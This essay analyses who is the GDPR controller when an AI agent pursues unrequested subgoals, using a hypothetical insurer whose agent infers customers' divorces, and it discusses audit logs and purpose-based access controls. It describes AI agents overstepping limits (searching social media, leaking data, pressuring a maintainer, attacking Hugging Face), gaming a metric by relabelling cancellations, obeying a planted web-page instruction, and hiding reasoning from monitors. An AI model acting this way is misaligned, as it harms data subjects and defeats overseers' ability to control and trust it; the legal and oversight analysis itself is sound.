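In an early example, *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents realistic tasks along with potentially sensitive information, and checked whether the agents used only what each task required. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude were all prone to using sensitive information unnecessarily. Those models are now well out of date, so the weakness could have disappeared in better models.

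More recent work gives little support to that hope. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents in a simulated workspace of six applications. The agents had to complete tasks while respecting "contextual integrity", the principle that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not the patient's employer. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, and several of the agents best at completing tasks were among the leakiest.

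The researchers warn against reading these rates as estimates for real use. They built the scenarios to be harder than a random sample of agents' work, and the workspace held no real person's data. The comparison between agents is more reliable than the rates, and it suggests that greater competence does not by itself make an agent more discreet.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) studies "tool calls", the requests an agent sends to other programs, such as a search engine or a booking service. The researchers wrote 90 scenarios by hand in healthcare, finance, travel and other fields, then tested software that removes unneeded personal data from each request before the agent sends it. On average, about 61.6% of the personal data in the scenarios was unnecessary for the task. This figure partly reflects what the researchers chose to include, so it does not show that deployed agents over-share three-fifths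 of the personal data they send.

These two studies mainly concern disclosure, as in step 5 of the insurer example, where C's agent sends customers' names to a broker. *PrivacySkills* (2026) uses fictional records to test whether agents avoid opening personal data that a task does not require, even if they would never reveal it. This is closer to step 3, the search for customers on social media. Step 2 is harder to test this way because the agent had permission to read the contact histories and disclosed nothing, but derived a new and sensitive fact from them.

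All such experiments need a standard for which data are necessary, and in a benchmark the researchers can set it in advance. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the "semantic boundary problem", which is how to determine what data a task requires when someone has expressed it in ordinary language, among the unsolved problems of limiting agents' use of data. "Book a table for two on Friday" nearly settles which data are needed, but "Cut policy cancellations this quarter" leaves this open, because almost any fact about a customer could improve the prediction a little. One researcher might mark the divorce inference as unnecessary because C could reduce cancellations without it, while another might accept it as relevant to the goal, and C's instruction gives no basis for deciding between them.

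## Who answers for a subgoal nobody specified

If insurer C's instruction doesn't settle whether its agent needed to know who was divorcing, C can go further and deny that it decided anything about divorces at all. Companies A and B can deny it too. The argument that this leaves nobody responsible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A controller is whoever determines the purpose of the processing.
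2. No person determined that the agent should find out who was divorcing.
3. Finding out who was divorcing was the purpose of that processing.
4. That processing therefore has no controller.

Even on that conclusion, the GDPR would still apply to the inference. In *NVSC* (Case C‑683/21, 2023), the judgment on the Lithuanian app, the CJEU held that the reasons for an operation have no bearing on whether it counts as processing. The divorce inference would therefore need a legal basis, and customers would have rights over it, but nobody would have to supply that basis or answer the customers.

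Mark Fenwick, Paulius Jurcys and Timo Minssen come close to this view in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (September 2026). They argue that consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an agent's intent in advance. But purpose limitation is a duty of controllers, so C could accept the whole criticism and still be a controller, though one that cannot do what the law requires.

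Whether premises 2 and 3 are true also depends on how we describe the purpose. Premise 2 is true if we describe it narrowly, as learning who was divorcing, but false if we describe it broadly, as cutting cancellations. The argument therefore works only if the law uses the narrow description.

### Whether the subgoal was a purpose

Regulators who treat agents as means would say that learning about divorces was only a way to cut cancellations, so C's goal supplies the purpose. That seems right for step 2, but C can reply that Article 4(7) defines the controller as whoever determines the purposes *and means*. The agent chose which data to use and about whom, and the EDPB reserves those choices to the controller. C's lawyer can therefore argue without premise 3 that a controller has to choose the essential means, that the inference was an essential means, and that no person chose it.

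The weakness of this version is that the EDPB's list divides decisions between two parties, to keep a processor from making choices that belong to its client. When C runs software for its own business, there is no second party, and the choice of data was open only because C left it open.

Courts have treated people who act for others as controllers of the data they process. DataGuidance, a legal research service, summarises a court decision on a lawyer who acted for a homeowners' association. The court held that a lawyer normally decides, without instructions from the client, which third-party data to process to carry out the client's mandate. It therefore treated the lawyer as the controller and found no sufficient legal basis for the processing. The Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner's *Privacy in Bavaria* (2024) lists a similar CJEU judgment of July 2024, which classed a former professional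 custodian, someone who manages another person's affairs, as a controller.

C would want to rely on the lawyer's case, because the client there had set an aim, left the choice of data to someone else, and was not held to be the controller. But the court was deciding between two candidates for controller, and it picked the one who had chosen the data. It did not have to decide whether the client would be the controller if the other candidate were software.

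Steps 3 and 5 serve C's goal just as step 2 does, but step 4 less clearly does. C asked for fewer cancellations "this quarter", so a score that the agent keeps for next quarter serves no goal C has set yet. If C starts another run next quarter and the agent uses the score, C is plainly using it for its own purposes. Until then, C is linked to the score by keeping the system that stores it.

Premise 3 is most plausible when the subgoal doesn't serve C's goal. Suppose a habit from training leads the agent to relabel cancellations as "transfers" so that the quarterly cancellation figure falls. C wanted customers to stay. The relabelling doesn't fall under any aim C had, however broadly it is described, and nobody else chose its purpose either.

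Even here the customer has a controller, because the false entries are in customer records that C keeps for its own purposes. Article 5(1)(d) requires C to keep those records accurate, and a customer can make C correct the entry without showing why the agent changed it. The argument is strongest for acts that serve nobody's goal and leave nothing behind in a system that somebody keeps for their own purposes, such as a message the agent sends to a stranger.

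### Whether any person determined it

Premise 2 is true if "determined" means "chose this step", but the CJEU has required much less. In *Jehovan todistajat*, the religious community was a controller because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even without written instructions about taking notes.

Releasing an agent with a broad goal looks like at least as much influence as the community had over its preachers. C picked the agent, connected it to the records and the web, gave it a target and could stop it at any time. The community had no comparable power over the preachers, who had their own religious reasons to preach and could have refused.

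The judgment still helps C's critics less than it seems to, because the preachers chose the data, whereas nobody made that choice in C's case. *Jehovan todistajat* shows that partial influence can make an organisation one of several controllers, but not the only one.

In *Google Spain*, a sole controller's software selected the data, but Google had written the rules of selection, and C had not. A court looking for the missing share could turn to A and B, whose training shaped how the model selects data. But neither seems to have had a purpose of its own in learning about C's customers.

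The wording of Article 25(1) suggests a simpler answer. It requires a controller to take protective measures both when it determines the means of processing and during the processing itself, which implies that the means can be determined before the processing starts. On that reading, C determined the means of step 2 when it chose and configured the agent. The reading fits ordinary software best, since its configuration largely fixes which data it will use. An agent settles some of the means during the run, and the GDPR was probably not drafted with that in mind.

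The Court's general approach, however, favours C's customers, who would hardly be protected effectively if steps 2 to 4 had no controller. The need for effective protection can't replace the requirement of actual influence, but C had a great deal of influence. It lacked foresight, which the Court did not require of Google.

### Creating a risk and failing to contain it

A critic of the argument could also reject premise 1 and say that responsibility should rest on whoever created the risk or failed to contain it. Three articles of the GDPR seem to support this:

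- **Article 24** requires measures to ensure that processing complies with the regulation, and to be able to demonstrate it.
- **Article 25** requires data protection by design and by default.
- **Article 32** requires security that matches the risk.

All three apply to a party that is already a controller, and Article 32 also covers processors. They set duties for these parties but do not make anyone a controller. According to Mondaq's account of *Russmedia*, the Court first found that the marketplace was a controller and only then required it to build in checks for sensitive advertisements.

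If creating a risk were enough by itself to make a company a controller, A would also be a controller in every deployment of its model. The GDPR is milder towards such companies, and Recital 78 says only that software producers should be *encouraged* to take data protection into account in their designs.

These duties can still apply to C through step 1. C is undisputedly the controller of the contact histories, so it must protect those data against its own agent as well as outsiders. Under Article 25(2), a controller may by default process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and who can access the data, which are close to the four essential means on the EDPB's list. A controller that gives an agent free choice over all of them has arguably breached Article 25 even before the agent acts.

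A customer whose marriage became known through step 2 or step 5 could therefore claim compensation from C for failing to contain the agent, without proving that C determined the purpose of either step. This claim avoids the gap argument but has two limits.

It gives the customer money but no control over the data. The rights to get a copy of the data and to have it erased apply against the controller of that data. If nobody were the controller of the inference, the customer would have no one to ask for a copy of it or for its erasure.

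It also does little for people whose data C did not already hold. The agent found a customer's new partner on social media. C held no data about that person beforehand, so it cannot have failed to protect any. The new partner can hold C responsible only if C is the controller of step 3 itself.

The AI Act instead restricts the use of unpredictable systems. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. If nobody can say what a system will do, that is a reason not to put it on the market. A data protection authority could reason similarly. If C can't limit which data its agent selects, the authority would probably conclude that C broke the law by using the agent, rather than that nobody was responsible for what it selected.

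### When a processor departs from its instructions

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that infringes the regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. For example, an accountant who sells a client's payroll data is answerable for the sale as a controller.

*NVSC* added a matching rule for the client. The CJEU held that an authority can fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf, except in three situations:

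- the processor worked for its own purposes;
- it processed the data in a way that was incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements that the controller had set;
- it processed the data in such a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented.

The Court said that the processor must be considered a controller in these situations. Its formal ruling concerns fines, but in its reasoning the Court refers more generally to the controller's "responsibility and liability".

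Suppose B hosts the agent and is C's processor. The own-purposes exception doesn't help C if B earns only a fixed fee. The exception for incompatible processing doesn't help either, because C set no framework for the agent to depart from. C would have to argue that nobody could reasonably think C had consented to steps 2 to 5. This argument is fair for step 5, since few insurers would give customers' names to a broker they had no dealings with. It is weaker for step 2, because C paid for a system that finds its own ways to reduce cancellations.

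Suppose instead that C had written "use contact histories from the past year and nothing from outside the company". A search of social media would then be incompatible with C's arrangements, and *NVSC* would point to B as the controller of step 3. B processed the data on its own servers and had undertaken to do so within C's limits. B might object that it determined nothing because the agent made the choice, but the Court did not require the processor to have had any particular state of mind.

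Now suppose C runs the same agent on its own computers, with the same written limits, and the agent searches social media anyway. B is no longer a processor, because it doesn't handle C's data. The agent can't be a processor or a controller, because each has to be a person or body. Both departure rules pass responsibility to another party, and there is no such party in this case.

C probably remains responsible for the search even if the agent broke C's written limits. To claim release, C would have to use the first half of the rule without the second, and treat those limits like the express objection that could have released the Lithuanian health centre. But *NVSC* distinguishes between processing that a controller carries out itself and processing that somebody else carries out on its behalf, and the departure rules qualify only the controller's responsibility for the second kind. Processing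 by an agent on C's own machines fits more naturally in the first kind, so the written limits bear only on whether C was at fault.

Whichever of B and C hosts the agent therefore answers for the search, even when the limits and conduct are identical. A deployer that wants the protection of the departure rules has a reason to let its supplier run the agent, and a supplier that hosts agents has a reason to make sure they stay within its customers' limits.

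### An agent compared with an employee

Like an employee, C's agent works inside the company, on the company's data and towards its targets. If an employee of C had thought of looking for divorces, C would almost certainly have to answer for it.

The CJEU clarified how far this responsibility extends in *Case C-807/21* (2023), known as *Deutsche Wohnen*. Berlin's data protection authority found that Deutsche Wohnen, a Berlin property company with about 163,000 homes, had stored tenants' documents, including tax and health insurance data, without a way to regularly erase those it no longer needed. The authority fined the company almost €14.4 million. A Berlin court discontinued the case, partly because German law allowed such a fine only if the authority first attributed the offence to an individual who represented or helped to run the company.

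The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit that condition. A company is liable for infringements by its managers and by anyone else "acting in the course of the business" on its behalf, and an authority does not have to identify the individual. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data law website, this makes companies answer for the conduct of all their employees, and probably of everyone who acts on their behalf. It says the Court tacitly assumed that an infringement can arise only from poor organisation, so the authority does not have to prove any organisational failing.

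If it matters so little which human acted, it would be odd for the company to escape responsibility because no human did. Still, the Court referred to a *person* acting for the company, so the judgment does not literally cover an agent. A fine also requires intent or negligence, which an authority would have trouble finding in the agent. It would have to look at what people at C did, such as releasing the agent without limits.

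*NVSC* makes that search easier because an authority may fine a controller that "could not have been unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if its management took no part and knew nothing. Early in 2026, C could have argued fairly persuasively that it had no reason to expect an agent to look for data nobody had mentioned. The same argument would sound much weaker after that summer's incidents.

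C is in an even worse position on compensation. In *juris*, where a publisher blamed an employee for unwanted advertising, the CJEU explained that Article 82 presumes the controller is at fault. To escape liability, the controller must prove that no breach of its own duties under Articles 5, 24 and 32 caused the damage.

The Court relied partly on Article 29, which allows people working under a controller's authority to process data only on its instructions, and Article 32(4), which requires the controller to take steps to ensure this. Article 32(4) mentions only natural persons, so C could argue that the duty doesn't cover software. That would be a strange result, because a company can configure an agent, record everything it does and switch it off, none of which it can do to an employee.

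### The employee with a grudge

Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) notes that a company might still try to avoid liability by arguing that an employee acted outside their duties and on their own account, a situation *juris* did not address. The British courts had already dealt with such a case under the UK's earlier data protection law.

The UK Supreme Court case *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondent)* (2020) concerned an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Another skirmish on the boundaries of vicarious liability* (2020) names him as Andrew Skelton and reports that he received a verbal warning for minor misconduct in July 2013. That November he copied payroll data, which Morrisons had entrusted to him, onto a USB stick. He put the data on a file-sharing website in January 2014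 and later sent them to newspapers. He received an eight-year prison sentence, and more than 5,500 employees sued Morrisons.

The claimants relied on vicarious liability, the rule that an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without being at fault itself. RPC's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020) explains that this rule applies to data protection claims. Morrisons still won because, according to XpertHR's summary of the ruling, *Supreme Court*, the employee, Skelton, had been pursuing "a personal vendetta" rather than furthering his employer's business.

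C's agent has no grudges or private interests, and everything it did in steps 2 to 5 was for C's business, so *Morrisons* does not help C there. The relabelled cancellations are a closer case, because the agent that disguised them was not furthering C's business in any useful sense. If that were the whole test, C could argue that it is in the same position as Morrisons.

Two features of the Morrisons case count against extending it to C. First, the claimants who lost against Morrisons could still hold Skelton responsible, because the trial judge had treated him as the controller of the data he leaked, though he was unlikely to be able to pay them. Releasing C would leave its customers with nobody to hold responsible. Second, vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong, so it is natural to end it where the other person's private affairs begin. C would be liable for its own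 processing, carried out by its own software, so there is no other person whose affairs could mark the boundary.

The comparison with employees therefore supports holding C responsible for the agent's conduct more often than for an employee's, because the exception for private conduct would rarely apply. It would apply if a person at C misused the agent for their own ends, since that person could be held responsible.

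### Whether the agent could be the controller

The gap would also close if the agent were the controller. Article 4(7) covers a natural or legal person, public authority, agency (meaning a government agency) "or other body". The agent chose the data, the people and the recipients, so on the facts it did much of what a controller does. C would then argue in its defence that the customers should complain to the agent.

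In *Amt der Tiroler Landesregierung* (C-638/23, February 2025), the CJEU accepted a controller that is not a legal person. The administrative office of the Austrian province of Tyrol had written to adults who had not had a Covid-19 vaccination, using companies to find them by matching the vaccination register with patient records. Tyrolean law named the office as the controller, but the office was neither a natural nor a legal person, so Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH) asked whether the GDPR allowed this.

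The CJEU held that the office could be a controller on two conditions. The office had to be able to meet a controller's obligations towards the people concerned, and national law had to determine, at least implicitly, the scope of the processing the office was responsible for. The term "other body" is therefore not limited to organisations that can own property or sue in their own name, and someone might argue that it covers an AI agent.

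An agent could perform some of those obligations. It could search its records for a customer's data, produce a copy, correct an error or delete a score, possibly faster than C's staff. But it has no money to pay compensation or a fine, it can't sign the contract that Article 28 requires with a processor, and no court could enforce a judgment against it. C could also switch it off before it answered any requests. The Tyrolean office, by contrast, had staff, a budget and the backing of a province, and it continued to exist while people pursued their complaints.

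The agent also fails the condition about national law, because no EU or national law names an AI agent as a controller. The Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner (2025) describes the case as one about the role of national law in designating a controller. The case rests on the second half of Article 4(7), which allows a law to name the controller when that law determines the purposes and means. The judgment therefore doesn't help decide whether something can become a controller simply by making choices.

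Ana Beduschi, who regards agents as tools, accepts in the University of Exeter's report that they may still shape processing by selecting methods and the order of tasks. Both views seem right. The agent's choices are real and matter to the people concerned, but naming a controller is meant to give those people someone who can be made to act. If a company could name its own software as the controller, it would have every reason to do so, and its customers would be left with a claim against something that has no assets.

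### The four answers applied to two cases

Under these rules, the controller could be the deployer, the provider, both or nobody. In many of the 2026 incidents the choice makes no practical difference, because OpenAI both trained and ran the agents. The British test of Claude Mythos 5 is more informative, because the UK's AI Security Institute ran agents on Anthropic's model. To pressure the maintainer of an open-source project, the agents presumably processed some of that person's personal data, at least an account name and messages. The UK defines a controller the same way the EU does.

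The other case is a planted instruction. During step 3, C's agent opens a social media page. The page's author has hidden a line in it telling AI agents to send the page any contact histories they can access, and C's agent does so.

| Controller | British test: pressure on the maintainer | Planted line: histories sent to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The institute, which set the challenge for its own research | C, for the histories and their security, but not for the stranger's use of them |
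| Provider | Anthropic, only for what it does with the data itself, such as studying transcripts | A, hardly; if it hosts the model, it has a processor's security duties |
| Both | Only if Anthropic also had a purpose of its own in the contact | Only if A decided something essential about the histories for its own ends |
| Nobody | Possible on the narrow description of the purpose | No; the author of the line is a controller |

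In the British test, the institute is the best answer, though not an easy one. The agents' goal was to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and they presumably put pressure on the maintainer to achieve it. The institute's own purpose was to learn how the models behave. The unsanctioned attack gave it such information, so the attack arguably served the institute's purpose even though nobody there wanted it. The institute could reply that its research concerned models and had nothing to do with this maintainer, and that reply would succeed if the purpose were described narrowly.

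The containment duties do not protect the maintainer, because the institute probably held no data about this person before the run and so had nothing to keep secure. Unless the institute was the controller of what its agents did, the maintainer has no one to ask for disclosure or deletion of what the agents collected. That is a good reason for a court to prefer the wide description, though not to add Anthropic as a controller. Anthropic's training may explain the behaviour, but the company did not choose the challenge and, as far as anyone has reported, had no use for the maintainer's data.

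The planted line is an easier case for the law than the British test. A person wrote the line to obtain the histories, so premise 2 is false. That person is the controller of the collection, even if nobody ever identifies them. C did not share that purpose, so C would not be a joint controller with that person.

C still has duties as the controller of the stolen histories. The transfer is a personal data breach, so C must normally report it to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and may also have to tell the customers. Whether C owes them compensation depends on its precautions. In C-340/21 (2023), after hackers had taken data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the CJEU held that a controller is not exempt from liability merely because a third party caused the disclosure. Conflict of Laws' *One, Two, Three, Fault* describes how that judgment strengthened the impression that the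 GDPR imposes strict liability. The Court corrected that impression a week later by describing the system as one of presumed fault. C can therefore defend itself by proving that its precautions were adequate, but that will be difficult if it let an agent with access to every contact history read strangers' web pages.

The question is harder to answer if another agent wrote the line. On the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised before they attacked Hugging Face, some agents took assignments from others, and no person had written those assignments. An investigator would then have to ask who ran the agent that posted the text, and for what goal. In that incident, OpenAI ran that agent too. On a board open to many companies' agents, the agent could belong to a company that had never heard of C, and its instructions could make no mention of contact histories.

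## What joint responsibility requires, and how parties can record who decided what

When several companies control a step together, each owes the customer a controller's duties for it. They may divide the work and cost among themselves, but the customer does not have to accept that division.

Article 26 of the GDPR requires joint controllers to agree who will perform which duties, in particular who informs people about the processing and who answers their requests. They may name a single contact point, and they must make the essence of the arrangement available to the people concerned. If B and C were joint controllers, C's customers should be able to find out what each company does with their data and where to send a request.

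A customer may write to either company, regardless of the arrangement. If she asks B for her score, B has to obtain it or get C to reply, normally within a month, rather than just refer her to C. According to the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, the arrangement doesn't bind data protection authorities either, so they can disregard the roles the companies chose.

Agents make such an arrangement hard to write in advance. C's agent and the data broker's agent could agree on a transfer within seconds, before anyone at either company knew of the other, and the companies could become joint controllers of it. An authority could fine them for having no arrangement. But the CJEU held in *UZ* (2023), a case about an asylum file that a German agency had sent to a court, that lacking an arrangement does not by itself make the processing unlawful in a way that entitles people to have their data erased.

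Responsibility is also harder to divide in practice when the supply chain is long. In *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?*, a response to the ICO's consultation on generative AI, the law firm Cripps mostly accepted the regulator's analysis. Its main concern was how developers, deployers and the "myriad other entities in the chain" would divide the duties.

### One award under two findings

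Article 82 gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers damage, including distress, from an infringement. The claimant has to prove the damage, since the CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that an infringement alone is not enough. There is no minimum level of seriousness.

If several controllers or processors were involved in the same processing and are responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it (Article 82(4)). A company that pays the full compensation can then recover from each of the others the share that matches that other company's responsibility (Article 82(5)). A processor is liable only if it breached the GDPR's duties for processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions.

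Suppose the insurer's agent infers that a customer is divorcing and stores a score for her. Two months later, another run uses the score to send her an offer for a single-person policy. Her husband opens the letter and learns that she plans to leave. A court awards her €3,000 for distress, a generous sum by current standards. In *Bindl* (2025), the EU's General Court applied similar rules for EU institutions and awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had caused his IP address to be sent to the United States.

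Two facts are in dispute. A's memory service keeps every note for 90 days, and without that fixed period, C would have deleted the score before the second run. B receives a list of the reasons customers leave.

- **First finding.** A's 90 days were a standard feature that C accepted, and B used the list only to provide C's service. C was the only controller, and A and B were processors that followed their instructions.
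- **Second finding.** A chose 90 days to study how agents use their memory, and B used the list to train its next model. The court treats the inference and the storage as one set of operations that all three companies controlled jointly. It puts C's responsibility at 60%, B's at 30% and A's at 10%.

| | First finding | Second finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pay the customer if she claims | C, €3,000 | A, B or C, each up to the full €3,000 |
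| C's final share | €3,000 | €1,800 |
| B's final share | €0 | €900 |
| A's final share | €0 | €300 |

The percentages are invented, and the GDPR gives no scale for setting them. Under the second finding, the customer would probably claim from whichever company could pay most easily. If that is A, A pays her €3,000 and then recovers €1,800 from C and €900 from B.

If B is insolvent, A cannot recover B's €900, and the GDPR does not specify who bears the loss. German law makes the remaining joint debtors cover it. If A and C split it in proportion to their shares, C would pay about €2,571 in total and A about €429. The customer keeps her €3,000 either way, because full liability puts the risk of insolvency on the companies.

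The second finding depends on the court assessing the two operations together. If the court assessed them separately, A would be a joint controller of the storage only, and would argue that the inference had caused the harm. The customer would answer that the letter depended on both operations, since C would have had no score to use if A had not kept it. A can escape liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

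A processor can also face the full claim. If B had been a processor and had contributed to the harm by breaching its security duties, the customer could have claimed the whole €3,000 from either B or C. The companies' contracts might also shift the final cost, for example if C had agreed to reimburse A. National contract law would determine whether that agreement was valid, but the agreement could not reduce what A owed the customer.

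Fines work differently because an authority fines each company for its own infringements, so no company has to pay another's fine and then recover the money. *Wirtschaftsakademie* allows for unequal responsibility, and Article 83 lists factors such as negligence, efforts to limit the damage, and the precautions each company took. Under the second finding, the authority might fine C for inferring divorces without a legal basis, B for training on the results, and A for keeping the score longer than necessary.

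### Evidence of who set a purpose

A and B have no share under one finding, while under the other A's share is €300 and B's is €900. The difference depends on why A chose 90 days and what B did with a list, and the evidence on both points is probably in the companies' own files. Controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR, and the ICO considers that this "hinges on" allocating the roles accurately. The companies could keep several kinds of record to help them do this.

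| Record | What it could establish in the insurer example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a processor | Which data C told B to use, and why | Choices that C left to the agent |
| Data-flow map | That C's system can send names to a broker | Routes the agent finds later |
| Impact assessment | That C considered a purpose and accepted its risks | Purposes that nobody considered |
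| Dated versions of the system prompt | C's exact goal on the day of the run | The effects of A's and B's training |
| Signed delegation | That an employee authorised the run, within limits | Why the agent used a permission |
| Agent identifier | That C's agent contacted the broker | Who wanted it to |
| Access rule tied to a purpose | That someone at C approved a use of the histories | What the agent infers from them |
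| Register of roles | How the companies classified each exchange | Whether a court would agree |

The law already requires some of these. Under Article 28(3), a contract with a processor must describe the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of data and the people concerned. The processor may act only on documented instructions. An impact assessment must describe the planned operations and their purposes, and assess whether they are necessary. If C's assessment listed "predict cancellations from signs of separation", C could hardly deny having chosen that purpose. If it mentioned only complaints and late payments, it would support C's claim that nobody had thought of divorce, but would also suggest that C had not examined what its agent could do.

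A signed delegation is a digital permission that names the person giving it, the agent, the permitted actions and an expiry date. Another company's system can use the signature to check that the person issued the permission and that nobody has altered it since. If C's agent had to present one before sending data to the broker's agent, the broker could see whether C had authorised the disclosure. Wee (2026) argues in *Trust by design* that agents shift attention from whether content is genuine to what a system did and under whose authority.

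*An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes ServiceNow's AI Passport, which keeps such limits outside the model. In a demonstration, an agent could process refunds under $25. A numerical limit like this is much easier to check than "use customer data only to improve retention", because two people could disagree about whether a particular search falls within that purpose.

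Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) lists three questions that ordinary logs can leave open: what the model saw, why it picked a tool, and under whose authority it acted. Darinor recommends collecting this evidence in the "harness", the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls. Before each call, the harness can save the full input and a code identifying the configuration in use, in storage that the agent can't alter. C should not rely on A to keep this material, because a provider may keep its copy for only 30 days or, under some of OpenAI's terms, keep no copy. The harness's copy may still lack messages that the provider inserted into the input.

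Courts also need to know that nobody rewrote the log after the dispute began. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source audit trail that the vendor runs but cannot edit, and that the customer can verify. It uses a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the one before. A hash is a short code computed from text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code, so altering an old entry breaks its link to the next. If C keeps a copy of the latest hash, it can also detect whether B has rebuilt the whole chain. The method can't reveal an event that B's software never recorded.

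### Access tied to a stated purpose

Most access systems check who is asking for which data, and sometimes the person's job or the data's confidentiality. Purpose-based systems also require a reason. A proposal by van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues (2025), in *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*, links that reason to the GDPR's rules on purpose limitation. It works like this:

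1. The designers translate general parts of the GDPR into rules that software can apply, for instance that a legal obligation is one possible basis for processing.
2. A privacy expert adds judgments about the case, such as which legal basis applies and whether people know the purpose.
3. A person or program asks to do something with the data.
4. The software combines the rules with the expert's judgments and tries to build an argument that the action is lawful.
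5. If it succeeds, it issues an authorisation and the access system allows the action. If it fails, the expert has to reconsider the case.
6. The software keeps the judgments and periodically cancels them, so that somebody has to review them.

At C, the agent would ask to read contact histories "to predict cancellations", and the system would grant access only if an expert had already made the necessary judgments. C would then have a dated record of an employee accepting that purpose on its behalf. That is better evidence of who set the purpose than a log entry showing that the agent opened a file.

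Van Binsbergen and colleagues wrote an example implementation and assessed their design against requirements they drew from the GDPR. They left how experts would interact with the system to future work, so the assessment does not measure how well the design would work in an organisation.

One weakness is that the software reasons about the purpose it is given, which may not be the real one. According to the paper, an earlier policy language, EPAL, does not validate stated purposes and leaves that to the application. An agent could ask for the histories to predict cancellations and then use them to identify divorces.

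Access control also applies only before the agent reads the data and does not limit what happens to the data afterwards. Usage control is more powerful because it keeps monitoring during use and can withdraw permission. That could help with step 3, when the agent starts searching social media. But step 2 may happen entirely inside the model while it reads files it is allowed to read, so the monitoring software would have nothing to detect until the agent wrote the inference down or acted on it.

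Some earlier systems arrange purposes in a hierarchy. C might put "predict cancellations" under "retain customers" and let permission for the broader purpose cover the narrower one. C would then have to decide whether "identify divorces" also belonged under "retain customers". The same disagreement about broad and narrow descriptions makes C's legal position uncertain, but here C would have to settle it before the run and record its answer.

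### Approval when the goal changes

Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University who used to advise the ICO on AI, proposes stopping an agent when its goal expands. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Navaie imagines a user who asks an email agent only to schedule a follow-up with a doctor. The agent sends the doctor's message to an outside summarising service, finds a discharge note that mentions diabetes, and labels the mailbox "endocrinology" to help with later sorting.

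Navaie's controls would work together as follows:

1. The platform stores the goal separately, in a form that people and software can inspect.
2. When the agent proposes something broader, such as sorting mail by health condition, the platform flags the change.
3. It checks whether the new purpose has a legal basis and is compatible with the old one.
4. It then blocks the change, asks for fresh consent or passes the decision to a person.
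5. Throughout the run, it records the agent's plan, every tool call, the categories of data involved and where the data went.
6. For each outside service, a register records whether the service is acting as a processor or a controller on that occasion, and links this to the relevant contract terms.

The article reports no tests of these controls, so their error rates and costs are unknown. The controls would also have to recognise when the agent's goal changes, which is easier when the change shows up as a new label on a mailbox than when it is an inference the agent never writes down.

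If the controls worked, they would help address the problem as well as document it. Suppose the platform asked C's employee whether the agent could look for signs of divorce. If the employee refused, the processing would not happen. If the employee agreed, a person would have chosen the purpose, and C could no longer argue that nobody had. An employee who approved 50 such requests a day without reading them might not give C much oversight, but C would still find it hard to disown those approvals.

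The register is more useful if it records facts as well as labels. Navaie wants the companies to agree on a fixed procedure for determining roles and build it into their software. That could give A, B and C a consistent answer within milliseconds, but the answer would not bind a court. In the €3,000 case, an entry such as "A keeps notes for 90 days for its own research" would help the court much more than "A: processor".

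### The UK regulator's 30 requests for evidence

In its call for evidence on agents, the ICO asks organisations how they handle many of these problems. By Rijo's count, eight of the 30 requests concern transparency, the most for any theme, and five each concern data security, accountability and automated decisions. The ICO then asks seven survey questions, including whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or stopped deployments.

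The most specific accountability request covers what developers should tell deployers, and it is also the one that matters most in the €3,000 case. Under it, A would have to explain why it keeps notes for 90 days, and B would have to disclose what it does with the reasons customers leave. C needs both answers before it signs a contract, and the customer may need them later to decide whom to sue.

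Requests about logs appear under three other themes:

- **Data security:** structured logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, in a form that reveals tampering.
- **Transparency:** summaries after a task, and audit trails showing what the agent did and with whose data.
- **Automated decisions:** how logs help organisations comply when a decision has several stages.

Such logs would help C's customer discover that an agent had scored her and that a later run had used the score. They would help her less to prove that B or A had a purpose of its own, because that depends on what those companies wanted from the data. The accountability request addresses that question more directly.

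Rijo also quotes the ICO's concession that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" of agentic AI, which also need governance, organisational and technical solutions. The ICO has not yet chosen a standard, so a company that builds any of these records now can't be sure they will meet the eventual code.

### The limits of a good record

Even a complete and unaltered log records only what people instructed and what the agent did. It can contain C's goal, the histories the agent read and the names it sent to the broker without establishing why the agent considered divorce relevant. Neely warns that the agent, if asked afterwards, will give a confident explanation that is worth very little in a dispute.

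The text a model writes while working is better evidence because it comes from the time of the decision, but it is incomplete. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

Records can indirectly help explain the agent's motives. If C has kept the prompt, the files and the exact model version, an investigator can repeat the run with A's original model to see whether B's training influenced the agent. The investigator would need many runs, because an agent may choose differently each time. The test would be impossible if A or B had withdrawn its model. The result would show only what influenced the agent, not whether B had a purpose of its own.

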